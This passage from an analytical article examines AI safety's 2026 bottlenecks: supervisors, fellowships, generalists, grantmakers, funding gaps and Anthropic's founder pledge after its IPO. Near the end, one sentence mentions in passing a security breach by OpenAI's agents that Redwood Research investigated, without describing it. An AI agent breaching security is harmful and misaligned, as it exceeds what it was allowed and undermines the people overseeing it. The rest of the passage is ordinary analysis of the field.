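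If that is right, AI could ease the shortage of supervisors now and worsen it later. A senior researcher who gives routine experiments to AI agents needs fewer juniors, and so has fewer people to supervise. But juniors have learned to judge research partly by doing those experiments, so cutting their jobs would reduce the number of future supervisors, unless people can learn that judgement some other way.

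Both studies summarise impressions from interviews. MATS chose the organisations, and neither study counted the good candidates employers had rejected for lack of a supervisor. The first study left governance organisations out of its analysis, and the second included few governance interviews. MATS runs a training programme and depends on donors, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter to employers. The finding that demand for juniors may fall is more credible in this respect because it goes against that interest. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman had not formally checked but thought the three types were still useful.

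### More than 2,000 fellows a year

The number of newcomers has grown far beyond the 60 whom MATS accepted in 2023. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete research fellowships in 2026, while the figure discussed on the forum for the whole AI safety workforce was about 1,400 FTEs. The two numbers measure different things, since some fellowships are part-time and one person may complete several. But even if only half of the fellows were separate people looking for work, there would be at least 1,000 of them, and the two latest counts of the workforce differ by roughly 300 jobs.

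Zurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The rate depends on who counts as an applicant. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of all applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Zurek also reports that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors were the only limit, every place would be full, so some programmes must be finding too few applicants who meet their bar, or too few who suit a particular mentor.

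Programmes may also be overlooking good applicants. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and Zurek notes that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later performance. Zurek suggests that programmes refer applicants they narrowly reject to each other, perhaps straight to the interview stage.

The review lists several kinds of people as scarce, but the evidence varies a great deal.

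| Scarce people | Evidence in Zurek's review |
|---|---|
| Senior researchers and research managers | MATS's second study; research by BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers |
| Information security specialists | A 2023 survey; a recent analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required these skills |
| People with both policy and technical skills, and experienced political operators | Unpublished data; the fullest public account dates from 2023 |
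| Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Unpublished data, including five interviews |
| Leaders of organisations | Anecdotes; a 2024 survey about effective altruism as a whole |

Zurek also lists grantmakers. Research managers are perhaps the most useful example for a reader choosing a career, because Zurek argues that a good one need not be a great researcher. In policy, the choice of candidates is narrower still because a post may require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold a particular citizenship or have a law degree.

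Zurek had worked in the field for four months and warned that much of the review relied on a few prolific sources, particularly MATS and Ryan Kidd. Its agreement with MATS's interviews therefore adds little independent support. Besides a headcount and data on founders, Zurek listed other information that nobody had published:

- hiring needs at policy organisations, on which there was almost no public information, and at foundations other than Coefficient Giving
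- forecasts of how those needs might change, for instance as AI improves at computer security
- whether enough leaders are entering the field, and how people who are not researchers come to lead nonprofits

### The missing generalists

In mid-April 2026, at least three forum posts argued that the hardest people to find were generalists, not researchers. Generalists here are people who run programmes, recruit staff, manage organisations or build the field in other ways. According to people who run talent programmes, research roles often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other roles often attracted only zero to five who met the core requirements. They counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else, the latter with around 300 participants a year.

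Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside AI safety, but many want programme managers who already know the field. In a small organisation, a programme manager may decide every week which people and projects deserve attention, and someone who understands AI risk poorly may choose badly. Zurek describes the resulting market as made up of junior people who are committed to the mission and senior people who don't share it.

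The scarcity of generalists depends largely on how long an experienced manager needs to learn the field. Some employers said a few weeks, and one reported that a senior hire with no background in AI safety had quickly made the organisation much more efficient. Others thought it could take months and that the attempt often failed. MATS found in its 2024 study that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety. If that is still true, employers could relieve part of the shortage by requiring less knowledge of AI safety.

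Zurek wrote that almost no pool of experienced fieldbuilders existed outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, Zurek explained that such people existed but had no common community or job title through which an employer could find them. Another commenter disagreed, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements had been doing this work for decades, and that tens of thousands of people in them belonged to networks an employer could search. On both accounts, the people exist and the difficulty is finding them. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends workshops that introduce such people to several kinds of risk and leave the field's internal debates for those who want to stay to learn later on their own.

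Kairos and Constellation opened a three-month residency for generalists in June 2026. It had 15 to 30 places and drew about 1,500 applications, an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%.

### Why applicants doubt the shortage

Some rejected applicants are skeptical of claims about bottlenecks. The anonymous post *On failing to get EA jobs* reported a secondhand claim that CHAI could take only 20 of 600 applicants, and quoted a representative of the Centre for the Governance of AI as saying that the competition probably made it not worth applying. The forum user schizoid rentoid called the bottlenecks "imaginary" and quoted a rejection from Coefficient Giving that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. But a large number of applications, like McAleese's 460, can't disprove a shortage, because it doesn't show how many of the applicants could do the job.

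A better version of the complaint is about how employers respond to the shortage. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum user named Nicolae asked why organisations with money did not create more jobs if their work was urgent and so many strong candidates wanted to do it. Conor, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that people with excellent credentials often lacked the skills or background knowledge for a role, and that organisations might not have enough managers to take on more staff. Nicolae replied that technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who were not perfect fits, and asked why funders did not put more into training managers if too few managers was the limit.

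Another commenter compared the recruitment campaigns to a restaurant that advertises a dish across the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement may be accurate about the food, but people who crossed town and couldn't get the dish will not come back.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals who had tried to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as government, technology and law. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, yet interviewees also described jobs that stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

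The recruiters' experiences were mixed. One routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. That supports the employers' claim that credentials are a poor guide, but it also means CV screening probably removes some of the people they want. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on how hard it was to enter the field, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

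Employers can be short of people while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. An organisation whose managers have time to supervise only one more junior will reject 299 of 300 good applicants, and may still spend months looking for a head of operations. But the applicants are right that employers have some control over the shortage, because employers decide how much knowledge of AI safety to require and how much time to spend on training.

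Better rejection letters could help measure how much of the shortage comes from each cause. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers templates that direct people to other opportunities, and Zurek wants programmes to tell applicants when they met the bar but were rejected because a programme or mentor was full. A programme that told applicants this would also know how many it had rejected for that reason, and could publish the number.

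## Is money now waiting for people to give it out?

In spring 2026, Julian Hazell, Sophie Kim and Luke Muehlhauser argued in separate forum posts that AI safety had more money than its grantmakers could give away. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years on its AI governance team, Kim was setting up a service to advise donors, and Muehlhauser was hiring for a team at Coefficient Giving. All three knew the work well, but each also had a reason to want more people doing it.

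### The case for more grantmakers

Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the number to between 70 and 90. He expected the narrower group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million per person. Manifund's later forecasts add up to $1.85 billion, which would be $31 million to $62 million per person.

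Hazell regularly saw proposals at Coefficient Giving that seemed good enough to fund, but his colleagues rejected or delayed them because nobody had time to assess them. He thought more grantmakers would also attract more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find good projects for them. According to Kim, in late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators and Longview had six people making AI grants.

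In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. That delay is much less harmful than losing $30 million, unless dangerous AI arrives so soon that late grants are useless.

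Much of the demand for staff comes from active grantmaking. An ordinary application comes with a plan, a budget and someone to do the work. An active grantmaker has to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, recruit a founder and help them start, and any of these steps can fail. Suppose judging a $1 million application takes two weeks and creating a project of the same size takes ten. In a 50-week year, a grantmaker could give out $25 million by judging applications or $5 million by creating projects. If staff time is the limit, each created project must do five times as much good as one funded through an application to justify the extra work.

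Coefficient Giving decided that the extra work was worthwhile, and closed a call for AI governance proposals to make time for it. Its shortage of grantmakers therefore comes partly from the method it chose. Muehlhauser thought the field needed dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology to verify agreements about AI. Coefficient Giving has since invited founders to take on ambitious AI safety projects through *Project Tailwind*, which may reduce the time its staff spend searching.

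### What happened when Coefficient Giving hired more people

The main evidence for the shortage of grantmakers comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. The team tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, about a sixth more per person. It judged that the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding nearly all the good projects at $40 million, its new members would probably have had to fund worse ones.

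But the people who judged the impact had made the grants themselves, and they wanted to hire more colleagues. They published no scores that an outsider could check. Many of the projects had barely begun, so the judgement was largely a forecast. The figures also don't show that hiring caused the increase. Coefficient Giving may have hired people after deciding to spend more, and a few larger grants to existing grantees can raise the total with little extra work. Even if the team was right about the impact of the $140 million, its next few hundred million might do less good.

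In 2025, a former leader of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had criticised this kind of informal judgement. The critic had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services that gave applicants points for results such as the number of apartments they provided. At the main AI safety funders, the critic found no similar written criteria and almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. The critic wanted these funders to score applications too, but to override a score if they could explain why it was misleading. Scores from before and after the team expanded would have allowed a rough test of its claim. Scores would be harder to design for AI safety than for homelessness services, though, because citations and meetings with politicians are poor measures of whether a project made a catastrophe less likely.

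Despite the staff shortage, Coefficient Giving is on track to commit at least the roughly $1 billion that Muehlhauser expected in May. It may still have passed over better projects because nobody had time to develop them.

### Why do good organisations still need money?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, replied by naming five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why, if money was waiting, Coefficient Giving hadn't given it to them. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two assessing grants, then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander thought that either this process worked and Coefficient Giving could use it too, or SFF was making harmful grants and should stop.

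Muehlhauser gave several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admired might still need money:

- It may want other funders, whose money is scarcer.
- It may have a use for more money that would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires.
- It may have found a new use for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reconsider every grantee every few months.
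- It may be waiting for staff to assess a renewal or a larger grant.

Hiring more grantmakers would help when plans go unexamined or renewals are delayed, but not when an organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving or a project falls below the funding bar. A funding gap is therefore little evidence of a grantmaker shortage unless its cause is known. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. Another noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's examples, most of them within the past year.

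Muehlhauser replied that SFF's evaluators almost always responded to applications, while his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. This is a reasonable answer to Alexander, because someone can be good at choosing among existing organisations without being able to create new ones. But it makes the case for hiring depend on whether active grantmaking works. A commenter who thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants asked for evidence that it does, and suspected that ordinary fieldbuilding might be a better use of the money.

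The public evidence is limited. Muehlhauser reported strong success with founders from outside his team's usual network, but gave no figures. Hazell said that many of the most impressive examples were too sensitive to publish. One public success is MATS, which received its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019, when it was a side project with five fellows. MATS shows how valuable an early grant can be, but it is weaker evidence that grantmakers can invent projects, because the organisers already had one.

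### Does a field this small need more grantmakers?

Another commenter divided the forum's estimate of 1,400 FTEs by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. The commenter couldn't see why this required more grantmakers, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant, and renewing a grant to an established organisation should be quick.

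The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who thought the figure of 1,400 was too low replied that the ratio should instead count people who could work in the field if someone funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals could also involve a lot of useful advice. For instance, a colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that the existing workforce must matter to some extent, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should obviously change jobs. The commenter also said that the number of people who could work in the field is almost unlimited.

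Both sides are partly right, because paying the existing workforce is a much smaller task than spending the available money. At McAleese's $200,000 per employee, 28 people cost $5.6 million a year, while 50 grantmakers with $1 billion between them have $20 million each. The current grantmakers could probably handle grants to the existing field. Spending the rest means bringing in new people or buying something expensive, such as computing power, and Coefficient Giving wants more staff for that work.

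Another suggestion was to investigate grants less thoroughly. One reader had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating less than they had a year earlier. Another warned that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, even small ones, and that donors often restrict how their money can be used. A bad grant can also do harm, and a reader cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI as an example. These objections are weaker when a funder is renewing a harmless project that has gone well, because the funder could save time at little risk.

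Readers were most sceptical about the hiring. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, yet rejected applicants were told in their letters that there had been more than 1,500 applications. He said that Coefficient Giving often ended a hiring round with fewer hires than planned because too few candidates met its bar. Readers asked why it didn't hire the runner-up if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unused. He answered that it sometimes did, but that managers' time was scarce too. He added that experience was not always necessary, since several people he had hired during or soon after university had moved a lot of money within 18 months, but that a lack of managers limited how many such people he could hire.

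Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. He wrote that a manager can check a researcher's paper before publication, but has a harder time quickly checking whether a new grantmaker has judged a project well. By his count, programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending doubled in 2025 alone.

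### Dividing up the work

Some newer projects try to give money out without waiting for the large funders to hire. One is grantmaking.ai, a public database where organisations and researchers can describe their work and how much money they need. It is meant to help donors find new projects to fund, whereas Manifund's *Trace* lists grants that funders have already made. Reviewers on grantmaking.ai can publicly recommend projects and build a record that might later earn them a budget of their own.

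The founders of grantmaking.ai planned to start with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, with decisions made in weeks. If the round went well, they hoped to give away about $1 million a month. That would be less than 1% of the money Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026, so the platform's main value may be to train grantmakers.

Kim has proposed separating the design of a project from the search for someone to run it, since few applicants are good at both designing and running projects. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does this. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, then helps find a leader and a funder. Its contributors do part of an active grantmaker's job without joining a foundation.

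Smaller funders can also issue conventional calls for applications. In autumn 2026, Hazell's new employer, Astralis Foundation, and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on countries other than the US and China. According to Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applicants could expect a decision within eight weeks.

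### Who is still short of money

Even when money is plentiful overall, it can be scarce for anyone the largest funder won't support. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours described this problem in January 2025, after advising on an SFF grant round. More than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community around LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the US also avoided its money because they didn't want to seem to be under American influence.

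Todd guessed that these groups could draw on only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that in the SFF round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. SFF gave away $19 million, more than its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but still could not fill all the gaps. Organisations that Good Ventures did support often got 80% of their income from it, so a change in its priorities could threaten them. Todd expected new donors to fill the most urgent gaps within a couple of years. Coefficient Giving still accounts for 54% of the money in Manifund's forecast for 2026.

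The law creates another funding gap by barring private foundations such as Good Ventures from giving to election campaigns and tightly restricting their support for lobbying. Individual donors can fund both. Kim argued that research charities had plenty of money in 2026 while lobbying and advocacy groups were short of it. Coefficient Giving estimated that the projects it recommended to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety.

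The critic from the Center for AI Policy thought grantmakers' preferences were partly to blame. By the critic's count, US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the funders' grantmaking teams had four people with academic backgrounds for every one with an advocacy background. Such teams might find research easier to appreciate and know the researchers personally. However, the critic's organisation had depended on these funders, and legal limits on foundations, rather than bias, could explain some of the imbalance.

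Election money has since become easier to find. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that political action committees (PACs) in favour of AI safety had become major funders. Leading the Future, a rival PAC that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. But campaign money doesn't pay for a think tank in Europe or for research on digital minds.

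### The Anthropic shares

Kim's main reason for urgency was the money that Anthropic's founders and employees might soon give away. The company's seven founders had each promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and each held about 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each founder's stake was worth about $6.8 billion. Donating 80% of that would come to about $5.5 billion per founder, or about $38 billion in total.

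The pledge's value then rose quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last price before the company went public. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The shares reached $119.68 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026).

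| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| April | February valuation of $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October | Last private share price | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November | $83 a share | $112 billion |
| 3 December | $119.68 a share | About $161 billion |

The last row is based on the assumption that the founders still hold the same number of shares. Their combined stake of $112 billion works out to about 9% of the company, down from 12.6% in Kim's April calculation, probably because new shares have diluted it.

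Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If the founders gave the field a tenth of the $112 billion over ten years, it would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But the founders may prefer other causes, and global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for donations.

The founders can also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as statements of intent that are not legally binding, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and many employees must wait until spring 2027. About half of the staff are in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares,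 worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for giving the money away.

So far, little of Anthropic's own giving has gone to what forum writers call AI safety. Canelakes lists $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. The clearest exception is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

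Even employees who want to reduce AI risk may give slowly. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Kim noted that Americans held $326 billion in such accounts in 2024, and that more than a third of the accounts make no grants in a given year. She wanted advisers in place before the employees could sell, so that less of the money would sit in these accounts.

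Some readers worried about what the new donors would support. One predicted that they would favour technical research, which reassures the public, over campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Kim broadly agreed that technical work would get most of the money. The gift to Public First Action shows that Anthropic will also pay for political work, though supporting safeguards is quite different from supporting a halt to development. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies could also come to depend on the success of the firms they investigate, if their next donors hold shares in them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gave the example of Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents and currently relies on Coefficient Giving.

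A reader of Kim's post recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX money was available, then faced a much higher bar for funding after it disappeared. The reader guessed that hundreds might have made costly decisions they later regretted. Anthropic is a working business with public accounts, so the comparison with FTX is loose, but a founder who hires staff now because they expect donations from Anthropic's employees is taking a similar risk.

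New donors would not necessarily make the field's income safer, because many existing funders also have money in AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent said that Claude had estimated 10%, and that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both heavily exposed to such a crash, which would hit them at the same time as Anthropic's employees. Another response was that a crash might not matter so much, because money for AI safety could be less valuable if AI had stalled.
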